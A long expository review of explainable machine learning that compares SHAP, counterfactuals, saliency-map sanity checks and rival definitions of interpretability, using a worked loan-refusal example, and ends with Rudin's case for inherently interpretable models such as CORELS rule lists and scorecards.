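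Real inputs are rarely independent, which makes the choice harder. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the values that unknown inputs tend to take given the known ones, but they often approximate this by treating the inputs as independent. Suppose half of applicants have both a missed payment and high debt, and half have neither. The definition gives each problem a share of 0.175, while the approximation gives the missed payment 0.15 and high debt 0.20. The approximation runs the model on people with only one of the problems, though no applicant has only one.

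Engineers often summarise a whole model by averaging the size of each input's SHAP values across everyone in the data. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls the result a "makeshift" global attribution. In the half-and-half population, the averages are 0.15 for missed payments and 0.20 for high debt, which don't show that most of the danger comes from having both problems at once.

### Counterfactual explanations

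Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations to help a person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. In their example, a letter tells an applicant that the lender refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have offered it if the income had been £45,000.

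To find such a statement, the software searches for a changed case $x'$ that is as close as possible to the real case $x$ but gets the desired output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term measures the gap between the model's output and the desired one, and $d$ measures how far the changed case is from the real one. The software raises $\lambda$ step by step, giving the gap more weight each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

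The refused applicant's risk would be 0.30 if only the missed payment were removed, and 0.20 if only the high debt were. Both are below the cut-off of 0.50, so removing either problem would get the loan approved. These counterfactuals hold in both populations, because they concern only the model and this applicant. Together they also show that the refusal depended on having both problems, which can't be seen from the SHAP values.

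The definition of distance still affects which counterfactual the software finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. With a crude measure of distance, some suggestions included unrealistic earlier grade averages of 8.4 or −1.6. The suggestions became realistic after the researchers scaled each input by how much it normally varies and favoured changes to only a few inputs.

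The counterfactuals also exposed a bias. For both black students in the example, the counterfactual included being white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged can't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes one way to get a different prediction and there may be others.

A single counterfactual can also be useless. An applicant cannot undo a genuine missed payment but might be able to pay off debt, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals. But if the missed payment is an error in the records, that counterfactual is the useful one because it tells the applicant what to dispute. The method also treats inputs as if people could change them separately, but somebody who cleared a debt by skipping another bill would have a new missed payment.

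The methods therefore answer different questions about the same refusal:

| Explanation | Missed payment | High debt | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all four cases weighted equally | 0.30 | 0.40 | Which simple sum best imitates the model around this case? |
| SHAP, each problem in 50% of applicants | 0.20 | 0.25 | Why is this risk above the average for these applicants? |
| SHAP, problems in 10% and 90% | 0.432 | 0.042 | Why is it above the average for those other applicants? |
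| Counterfactual | Risk falls to 0.30 without it | Risk falls to 0.20 without it | What change would get the loan? |

### Saliency maps and the randomisation tests

For images, a feature attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, a picture highlighting the pixels that influenced the model's output. In 2018, researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter test. If a map shows what a network has learned, then erasing what the network has learned should change the map.

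They did this with two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these false labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on false labels did no better than chance on new images, so it had not learned to recognise digits.

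The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The plain gradient measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM makes a similar calculation for larger regions. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

With Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the image, randomizing the network's weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer but left the outline of a bird visible, so a person would probably have accepted the map. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the visible outline to the multiplication, which lets shapes in the image show through regardless of what the network does. They also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency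 maps.

In the loan case, an explanation tool would fail this test if it gave applicants the same reasons after the credit model was replaced with random numbers. But the experiments covered only saliency maps for images, not LIME or SHAP. Passing also doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, since it can respond to changes in a model and still misdescribe it. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as an aid to future evaluation rather than "a verdict on existing methods".

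*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) summarises a later reply, which argued that the results depend on the images. The reply used pictures that combined several objects, or parts of objects, so that the features relevant to each class were in different places. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, which weakens the claim that the method ignores the model altogether. Its maps of ordinary photographs are still no more trustworthy to look at, because a viewer has little chance of noticing that a map is wrong when the photograph has a single object in the middle.

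Researchers still use the original test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a newer kind of image classifier and found that its maps changed substantially, as they should. This result is favourable for the new design but does not change the findings about older methods.

### When explanation tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) examined LIME and SHAP more closely in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies, all of whom used such tools. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

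Nearly all the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different explanation methods, since each method calculates something different. They cared about whether the methods named the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures and used them to compare six explanation methods on tables, text and images.

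One of the tables described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each. Six methods make 15 pairs, and for a neural network trained on this table, ten of the pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. In those cases, one method tended to rank high the inputs that the other ranked low. Disagreement was generally stronger on a table of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each. It was stronger still on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

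Some methods did agree closely. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP used the same large regions and had a rank correlation of about 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared at the level of single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. On the defendants' table, methods with similar formulas also tended to agree. This fits the loan example, in which the rankings differ because they answer different questions. Disagreement between two methods therefore doesn't prove that either is unfaithful, but a user who doesn't know which question each ranking answers has no good way to choose between them.

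Krishna and colleagues also gave conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and almost another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Intuition is a poor guide here because people who pick the most plausible explanation will tend to discard findings they didn't expect. In the husky experiment, LIME was useful because it showed something that many of the students hadn't expected.

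Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven had personal rules for picking a method, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Faithfulness is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer, and some measures require accessing or retraining the model.

One response was to change how models are trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the goals of training, so that engineers can decide how much disagreement to tolerate. This may well make explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It also loses part of the original appeal of post-hoc tools, since the lender has to retrain its model to make the explanations agree more.

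People can also manipulate the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP, as other research cited by Krishna and colleagues shows.

### How data scientists read the output

An accurate explanation is useful only if the person reading it can use it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They added faults to census data on income, based on problems that data scientists had described in interviews. For instance, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing data. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38, and the charts explaining the model showed the jump.

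In the main observation, eleven data scientists worked with the data. Five used SHAP to explain a complex model, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Only four questioned the jump at 38, and the participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another hadn't fully grasped what SHAP values were, but reasoned that the tool was popular and must show them for a reason.

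This failure differs from the one Adebayo and colleagues found. The charts showed a real pattern in the model, but most of the users explained it away or didn't notice it.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues gave about half of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs seemed most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were not ignoring the charts, but they were no less willing to put the model into use. Across all groups, only 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for readiness for use.

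People with the GAM read the charts more accurately than people with SHAP and found the work less taxing, which supports inherently interpretable models. But the two tools explained different models, so the comparison isn't clean. Users over-trusted the GAM too, so a lender that switched to a readable model would still need people to read it sceptically. Kaur and colleagues (2024) later cited several other studies of practitioners and ordinary users in which tools of both kinds failed to work as intended.

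### What the methods definition asks of a lender

Under the methods definition, a builder can keep the black box but must still decide, for example, which people SHAP should compare the applicant with or how wide LIME's neighbourhood should be. The builder should record these decisions alongside the explanations. Post-hoc tools probably work best for the builder's own debugging. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on message headers or snow can check by removing them, so a misleading explanation wastes some time but harms nobody.

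A vendor that calls its credit model "explainable" in this sense may mean only that the product prints a ranking beside each score. A buyer can ask which comparison produced the ranking and whether it changes when the vendor randomises the model, but only someone with access to the model's internal numbers, or the means to retrain it, can run the tests that Adebayo and colleagues designed. Counterfactuals are easier to check from outside, because the buyer can enter the applicant again without the high debt and see whether the risk falls to 0.20.

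The choice of tool can matter most to the refused applicant. If 90% of applicants have high debt, a letter based on SHAP would name the missed payment as by far the main reason. The applicant can't undo a missed payment and might reasonably give up, although paying off the debt would get them the loan if the lender kept the same model and cut-off until they tried again. A letter with both counterfactuals would make this clear. But the methods definition covers only how to produce an explanation, so it doesn't require the lender to send one, or to listen if the applicant replies that the missed payment never happened.

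## First attempts to say what the word means, 2016 to 2020

A lender that ordered an "explainable" credit model in 2018 could have received a ranking of inputs, a short list of rules, or a black box that printed a sentence beside each score. Adadi and Berrada's survey treated the growing number of techniques as one research field. Other authors asked what the techniques were for and whether "explainable" had a single meaning.

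### Several properties under one name

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. Perhaps everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down. After reading the literature, he concluded instead that authors were using the word for several different properties. He put post-hoc explanation in a category of its own, apart from transparency, which has three senses:

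- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The four-number loan table is easy to simulate. A decision tree that uses 20 yes-or-no facts is a harder case, because it reaches each prediction in at most 20 questions but can have more than a million end points. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may need to be split into two kinds, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. A loan officer could check one refusal by hand and still not know how the tree treats other applicants.

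Decomposability can fail even in a simple weighted sum. In a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Somebody who read a positive weight on its own might conclude that vaccination causes flu.

Lipton used these distinctions to dispute the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are always more interpretable than deep neural networks. The training of linear models is better understood, but to match a network's accuracy they often need heavily processed inputs, while the network can work from raw inputs that people recognise. He also pointed out that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. They explain their decisions after the fact, and not always honestly. Admissions officers, for example, have used words such as "leadership" and "originality"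 to disguise racial or gender discrimination.

Lipton's three senses of transparency give the design definition specific properties to require, and his post-hoc category fits the methods definition. He doesn't choose between them. He asks anyone who claims transparency to say which kind they mean, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its objective and show that the explanation meets it. That leaves the lender to decide which property it needs. He also observes that little published work had dealt with contesting decisions, which is central to the governance definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by his three senses of transparency, though it also calls interpretability ill-defined.

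In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017), Doran, Schulz and Besold classified systems by what the user receives. They first counted "explain" and similar words in conference papers from 2007 to 2016. The words were far more common in cognitive science than in machine learning. Neural-network researchers tended to use them near "methods" and "algorithms", and language researchers near "features" and "examples". Word counts are crude evidence, but these are consistent with different fields meaning different things.

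In the loan case, an opaque system would give the officer only the figure 0.80. An interpretable system would let the officer study how the inputs produce the output, as the table does. A comprehensible system would print symbols beside the score, such as "missed payment" and "high debt", and the officer would have to work out how they relate to it. Such a system could still be a black box inside, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls a "communicating black box". Doran and colleagues compare comprehensible and interpretable systems to two ways a doctor explains a diagnosis. The doctor tells a patient the main signs of the illness but takes a colleague through the technical steps from test results to diagnosis.

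Doran and colleagues thought neither kind of system explains anything, because users have to assemble the explanation themselves and may assemble different ones. They called a system "truly explainable" only if it had a reasoning program and a store of background knowledge, and used them to derive the explanation for the user. This resembles Swartout's XPLAIN and comes close to the design definition. But their sketch leaves open whether the explanation would match the model's computation. The reasoning program could use a sensible account of household budgets to link high debt to default, even if the network relied on something else.

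*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) argues that there is no practical need to separate interpretable from comprehensible systems, since hidden workings only limit how accurate an explanation can be. The distinction is still useful to a buyer, because a system that prints plausible words may offer no way to check them.

### When a decision needs an explanation

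In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to people in terms they can understand. They admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, so their definition mostly shifts the difficulty to the word "explanation". Their account of when people need explanations is more useful. Software that sorts post or serves advertisements can do without them, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works well enough.

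They argue that explanation becomes necessary when people cannot fully specify the problem. An incomplete specification is different from uncertainty. If few past borrowers had both a missed payment and high debt, the figure of 0.80 would be uncertain, but a statistician could put a range around it. The lender also wants its decisions to be fair, and nobody can list every form of unfairness in advance. Training rewards the model only for accurate predictions, and more data of the same kind would not add fairness as a goal. An explanation can at least let people see the effects of that omission.

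Doshi-Velez and Kim also complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation instead:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. Loan officers might review actual applications with and without explanations, while researchers count the mistakes they catch. Explanations written by people provide a baseline.
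- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and often lay people. Participants might see an explanation and an applicant's details, then predict the model's output or say what would have to change for a different one.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. It measures a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules, and makes most sense after human experiments have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

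By this standard, LIME's recovery of more than 90% of the important inputs was a functionally grounded result, and the husky experiment was closer to a human-grounded one. Neither shows that a loan officer would make better decisions with LIME.

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to fill a large grid of tasks and methods with experimental results, then find out which features of a task, such as the time available, predict the method that helps. Filling the grid would take many experiments, because each cell needs its own. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes working out what the task and user require as a separate step, then using the answer to guide the design of the algorithm.

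These tests apply equally to readable models and post-hoc explanations, so they favour neither the methods definition nor the design definition. They also do not specify whose task matters, so a lender could run an excellent application-grounded study with its loan officers without including any applicants.

### Whether anyone needs the concept

Maya Krishnan takes a more radical position in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" and related terms lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, a complaint repeated in later calls for formal definitions. She also argues that such vague concepts are poorly suited to solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability, and that people can meet most of the underlying aims in other ways.

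The loan case partly supports her argument. A lender worried about discrimination can compare refusals and mistaken refusals across groups of applicants, and a buyer worried about accuracy can test the model on new borrowers. Neither test requires an explanation of the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves say that once researchers had formal criteria for fairness and privacy, research on both flourished without the need for interpretability.

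The best reply draws on their point about incomplete problems. A test finds only the kinds of fault somebody thought to test for, whereas an explanation may reveal an unexpected one, as LIME did with the message headers. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adds that past accuracy cannot show whether a model has learned patterns that will hold when conditions change, and that nobody can assign blame for an unexpected harmful decision without understanding why the model made it. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues more narrowly that in medicine, opacity is a problem to the extent that it might stop a model from working in new settings or hamper the joint decisions of clinicians and machines.

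Krishnan's argument is probably right about aims that people can measure directly, because a vague demand for explanations may distract from a better test. It is weaker for a loan applicant, who can't tell from a low error rate across all borrowers which record to dispute in their own case. A counterfactual explanation would show them, and the lender could provide it without first settling what "interpretable" means.

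### What people want to know when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) asked how people explain things to one another. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. With Howe and Sonenberg, he had already warned in *Explainable AI* (2017) of "inmates running the asylum", meaning experts who build explanations that suit themselves.

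Miller's main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, which he calls the foil. Suppose the applicant's neighbour got a loan with equally high debt but no missed payment. If the applicant asks why the lender treated the two of them differently, the answer is the missed payment. If they ask about a colleague who got a loan with a missed payment but little debt, the answer is the high debt, which is also a true explanation of the same refusal.

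A contrastive question can be easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer only has to cover the differences between the two cases. However, people often don't state the alternative, or foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but not if it was turning on the air conditioning. A lender's software would have to infer which alternative the applicant had in mind, or ask.

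XAI researchers sometimes use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as synonyms, which Páez considers a mistake. A contrastive explanation cites something that did happen, such as a missed payment, rather than a hypothetical change.

Explanations are also selected, in that people rarely expect a full list of causes and instead pick one or two, influenced by various biases. Explanations are social too, because the explainer adapts them to what the other person seems to believe, often in a conversation. Miller adds that probabilities help less than causes. An applicant who learns that 80% of people with both problems default may still wonder why the combination is so dangerous, and a model that has learned only correlations cannot provide the answer.

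Miller holds that presenting causes is not enough to explain a decision. By that standard, the output of LIME or SHAP is at most raw material, because somebody still has to select the parts that answer the person's question. He adopts Lipton's view of explanation as post-hoc, which supports the methods definition, but a conversation in which the applicant can argue back is closer to the governance definition. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter made that connection in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), using similar research to argue for interactive explanations that make decisions easier to contest.

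The findings do not establish how faithful an explanation must be. Miller allows that persuasion may sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, if the aim is to win trust. A lender could take this as permission to cite whichever reason applicants accept most readily. The evidence also comes mainly from people explaining things to each other. People may well expect the same of software, but that needs separate testing. Miller's account remains influential, and *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) builds on it.

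### Explainable to whom?

DARPA had designed its programme around an end user who needed to understand and appropriately trust a system. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues thought the programme's definition left out other purposes, including fairness. They included the audience in their own definition: given an audience, explainable AI is AI that "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

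This complicates the design definition. Linear regression is a standard example of a transparent model, yet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say it may need post-hoc explanation, mainly charts, for a non-expert audience. The lender's engineers could therefore build a model that they can follow completely but that remains opaque to the applicant.

Their definition covers both readable models and post-hoc techniques. It doesn't specify how accurate the "details or reasons" have to be, and they acknowledge in the survey that understanding is hard to measure objectively. The definition names an audience, but that didn't mean researchers were serving it. In the survey's breakdown of the literature by goal, more than 100 papers fell under giving useful information, 14 under fairness and one under privacy.

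Sokol and Flach (2021) later argued in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that transparency gives people insight into a model, but explainability requires the chosen audience to reason from that insight and come to understand the model.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains why the audience matters. He holds that a system is opaque only relative to somebody who lacks the knowledge needed to explain its behaviour. He illustrates this with a loan-risk system, using questions that the vision scientist David Marr developed for studying the mind. Applied to the refusal, they look like this:

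| Person | Main question | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | What does the system do? | Which facts to enter and which output to pass on |
| Loan officer | Why does it do that? | What 0.80 indicates about the risk of default |
| Applicant | Why does it do that? | Which facts contributed to the refusal |
| Regulator | Why does it do that? | Whether the model links, say, foreign birth to high risk |
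| Developer | How does it work, and where? | Which internal parts to change, and sometimes which hardware |

Only the developer normally has to look inside the model. The loan officer, applicant and regulator need to connect its inputs and outputs to facts about the world, and Zednik thinks post-hoc tools can often help them do so. This view favours the methods definition, but his list of people, which includes applicants and regulators, is closer to the governance definition.

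However, he argues that the applicant may learn which factors mattered but not how the model calculated the result, because personal data belong to the applicant while the processes that handle them belong to the company. This would be a poor arrangement if the calculation itself were at fault, unless a regulator or someone else could examine the calculation for the applicant.

### Does the audience decide what counts as an explanation?

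Páez goes further and recommends that XAI aim at understanding instead of explanation. Philosophers of science usually require explanations to be true, and a simplified copy of a black box is not strictly true of it. But people can learn from representations that are literally false. An underground map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, and these distortions help passengers understand the network, provided the map shows the right lines, stations and connections.

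A simplified model can work in the same way if it fits the black box well enough, its limits are disclosed and its intended user can understand it. Páez is less satisfied with tools, such as LIME, that only show how outputs change with inputs. He writes that relying on them alone means trusting the model like an oracle. He therefore accepts post-hoc explanation but asks more of it than many supporters of the methods definition do.

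Páez goes too far when he says that true causal explanations of black-box decisions are impossible in principle. He points to randomness in training, among other things, but a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can also record every calculation, though it is hard to turn that record into something people can understand.

Zednik and Páez both face a more general objection. If a good explanation is whatever suits the audience, then a letter telling a loan applicant that they "did not meet our lending criteria" might count as one whenever the applicant is satisfied. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) favours audience-relative theories and discusses how to keep them from becoming merely subjective.

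The audience can determine which question an explanation answers, but the answer still depends on the model. The applicant gets one answer when comparing the refusal with the neighbour's loan and another when comparing it with the colleague's. The lender could not truthfully blame the applicant's district in either case, because the model never receives an address. Páez similarly insists that the map show the right stations, and he rejects theories of explanation that lack any objectivity.

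This answers the objection that any explanation is acceptable, but people with different interests may still ask different questions. The lender may prefer to explain why the risk is above average, while the applicant wants to know what would get the loan approved. Neither Zednik nor Páez offers a rule for deciding whose question the lender must answer.

### Writing the purpose into a specification

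A buyer who accepts that explanations depend on their purpose has to turn that purpose into requirements. Raymond Sheh and Isaac Monteath offer a way to do this in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*. The paper's references stop at 2018, so it is a poor guide to current technology. It sorts explanations along three dimensions:

- Source: the explanation may come from the process that made the decision, or it may be post-hoc.
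- Depth: it may cover only how the model used the facts of the case, or also how training produced the model.
- Scope: it may justify particular decisions, or teach people how the system behaves more generally.

In the case of the refused loan, the lender could identify the facts that mattered by listing the missed payment and the high debt in a letter. Adding that the risk exceeds 0.50 only when both are present would show how the model used them. For the deeper explanation, the lender would have to explain where the 0.80 came from, perhaps by reporting how often past borrowers with both problems defaulted.

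Different applications need different kinds of explanation. If a service robot surprises somebody, Sheh and Monteath think a plausible story may serve the person better than the true reason. An investigation or a compliance check needs the true reason and an account of how the model came to work that way. They set aside how to present an explanation to its audience, partly because they expect developers and domain experts to have the strictest requirements for where the explanation's information comes from.

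A refusal letter doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it is both customer service and evidence of how the lender treats people. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell a true account from a plausible one. If the lender classified its letters as customer service, an applicant could receive a convincing but false explanation and never know. A buyer would do better to require the compliance standard for anything an applicant might use to challenge a decision. The paper reports no trial of the scheme with real buyers, so how well it works in practice is unknown.

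Specifying a readable type of model does not guarantee a useful explanation either. Suppose the right rule is to refuse anyone whose debt exceeds their income. A decision tree that compares one input at a time with fixed thresholds can only approximate that rule with a long series of smaller rules. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* uses the same kind of rule as an example and concludes that the tree's rules are about as informative to a person as a neural network's weights.

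## Explainable only if built to be understood, 2018 to 2026

A buyer could ask for a model that doesn't need a separate explanation, instead of specifying what an explanation should contain. Rudin made the case for such models in 2018. Her argument is the main one behind the design definition, although she uses "interpretable" for what that definition calls "explainable". She also proposed that researchers call approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations". In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) complain that much of the literature on explainability confuses it with interpretability.

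### The argument against separate explanations

Applied to a lender, Rudin's argument runs as follows:

1. If a separate explanation always matched the black box, the lender could make its decisions with the explanation and throw the black box away.
2. So if the lender still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong in some cases.
3. People who read an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.
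4. When a decision can seriously harm someone, that is reason enough not to rely on the explanation, or on a black box that people trust because of it.
5. An interpretable model with the same accuracy usually exists, so the lender should use that.

Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. If the same rate held for refusals, about 100 of every 1,000 refusal letters could give a wrong explanation, and the applicants who received them would have no way of knowing.

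An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model to approximate COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be rearrested. Race mattered in the simpler model even after they allowed for age and criminal history, so they concluded that COMPAS depended on race in the same way. Rudin argues that this did not follow. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and a linear approximation may give weight to race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

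The first step of her argument works for explanations that predict the model's output in every case. In the loan example, the rule "refuse if there is a missed payment and high debt" reproduces every decision, so the lender could decide with that rule alone. But many explanations cover much less, and they can be incomplete without being wrong. The statement that this applicant's risk would be 0.20 without the high debt is exactly true of the black box, but a lender couldn't use it to decide other applications.

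Rudin also objects to explanations that are incomplete. She shows two saliency maps of the same photograph, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. The maps show which part of the image the network uses but not what it does with that part. Counterfactuals leave out how hard a change would be for the applicant. One applicant may find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which. These are good reasons to distrust many post-hoc explanations, but they don't show that all of them must be false.

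A poor explanation is also a weak reason to distrust the black box, because a lender can test a model's accuracy on new borrowers without explaining it. Rudin's argument is stronger as a claim about evidence: an explanation that may be wrong in an applicant's case can't be their reason for accepting the decision.

### Approximations with known limits

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies, much as Páez does, that an approximation can still produce knowledge if its users acknowledge its limits and test what it suggests. If a post-hoc tool suggests that a certain protein matters in a disease, for example, the explanation only has to give researchers a hypothesis they can test by experiment.

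Oh limits the defence to scientific uses of models that researchers can inspect, and reports some results that favour Rudin. Finding an explanation that is both readable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models, and methods such as SHAP can provably do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves.

The defence also works for a lender's engineers, but much less well for an applicant the lender has refused. A scientist misled by an explanation wastes an experiment, whereas the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem before finding out.

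John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, tested how much different explanations help people in the applicant's position. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan on the basis of six facts. One group of 100 received no explanation. Another saw the points that a simple model gave to each fact. The other two groups received Shapley values or counterfactuals for a small neural network, which was about as accurate as the simple model. Everyone then answered two questions on each of three topics:

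| Average correct answers, out of 2 | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this fact help or hurt the application? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| What change would improve the chances? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What if other facts had been different? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values helped most with the first topic and barely helped with the second. Yet people who saw them rated their ability to improve the application at 4.46 out of 7, against 3.97 for people with no explanation. The points system helped on all three topics. The comparison is a little unfair to the counterfactuals, which covered only the amount and length of the loan, so they couldn't help with the last pair of questions. Although the study used only one imaginary refusal, it is direct evidence that a readable model can help applicants more than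 a post-hoc explanation of an equally accurate black box.

### Rule lists, and the comparison with COMPAS

Most training procedures look for the model that makes the smallest errors on past cases. To get a readable model, the builder adds a penalty for being hard to read. Rudin and colleagues write the general problem like this:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

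Here $\mathcal F$ is the family of models the builder will consider, the $z_i$ are the $n$ past cases, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the builder would give up for readability. The builder can also impose strict limits, such as a maximum number of inputs.

In a rule list, the penalty is usually on the number of rules. Older software built these lists greedily, choosing whichever rule looked best at each step, and could end up with 200 conditions where five would have done. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) introduced CORELS, a program that finds the best list in its family and proves it is the best. CORELS builds lists from the first rule onwards and calculates the best score that any continuation of an unfinished list could reach. If a complete list has already beaten that score, CORELS discards the unfinished list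 and all its continuations. It usually finds the best list within seconds and finishes the proof within about ten minutes.

Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on the data that ProPublica had collected from Broward County, Florida. They set the penalty so that each extra rule had to reduce the error on the training data by at least half a percentage point. One of the resulting lists reads:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
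2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Across ten test sets, CORELS lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points. Random forests and the other algorithms in the comparison were not more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

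This result is striking for a model that fits on an index card, but the comparison with COMPAS has limits. The researchers counted every medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest, which discards some of the information in its 1-to-10 scale. COMPAS is also a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks its documentation shows that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison therefore suggests that courts gain no accuracy from paying for a secret formula, while the comparison with random forests is better evidence that complexity doesn't help.

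Short rules also leave fewer chances for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS may need more than 130 answers about each person. If 1% of answers were entered wrongly, and the mistakes were independent, about 73% of 130-answer forms would contain at least one.

The list may still be unfair, because like COMPAS it wrongly predicts arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this may be because black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone reading the list can see that age and criminal record decide the prediction, and can argue about whether they should. The researchers don't recommend using these particular lists, and warn that they are unsuitable for making policy because they are not causal and ignore that some mistakes do more harm than others.

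### Scorecards, additive models and prototypes

A scoring system assigns each fact a small whole number of points and converts the total into a risk. Rudin describes one that predicts arrest within three years of release. Among other items, it adds a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, a total of 1 means 50%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model tends to make it less accurate, so the software that builds scoring systems searches directly among whole numbers. Hospitals use a scorecard from Rudin's team called 2HELPS2B to predict seizures after a stroke or brain injury, according to Duke Magazine's *Beyond AI's Black Box*.

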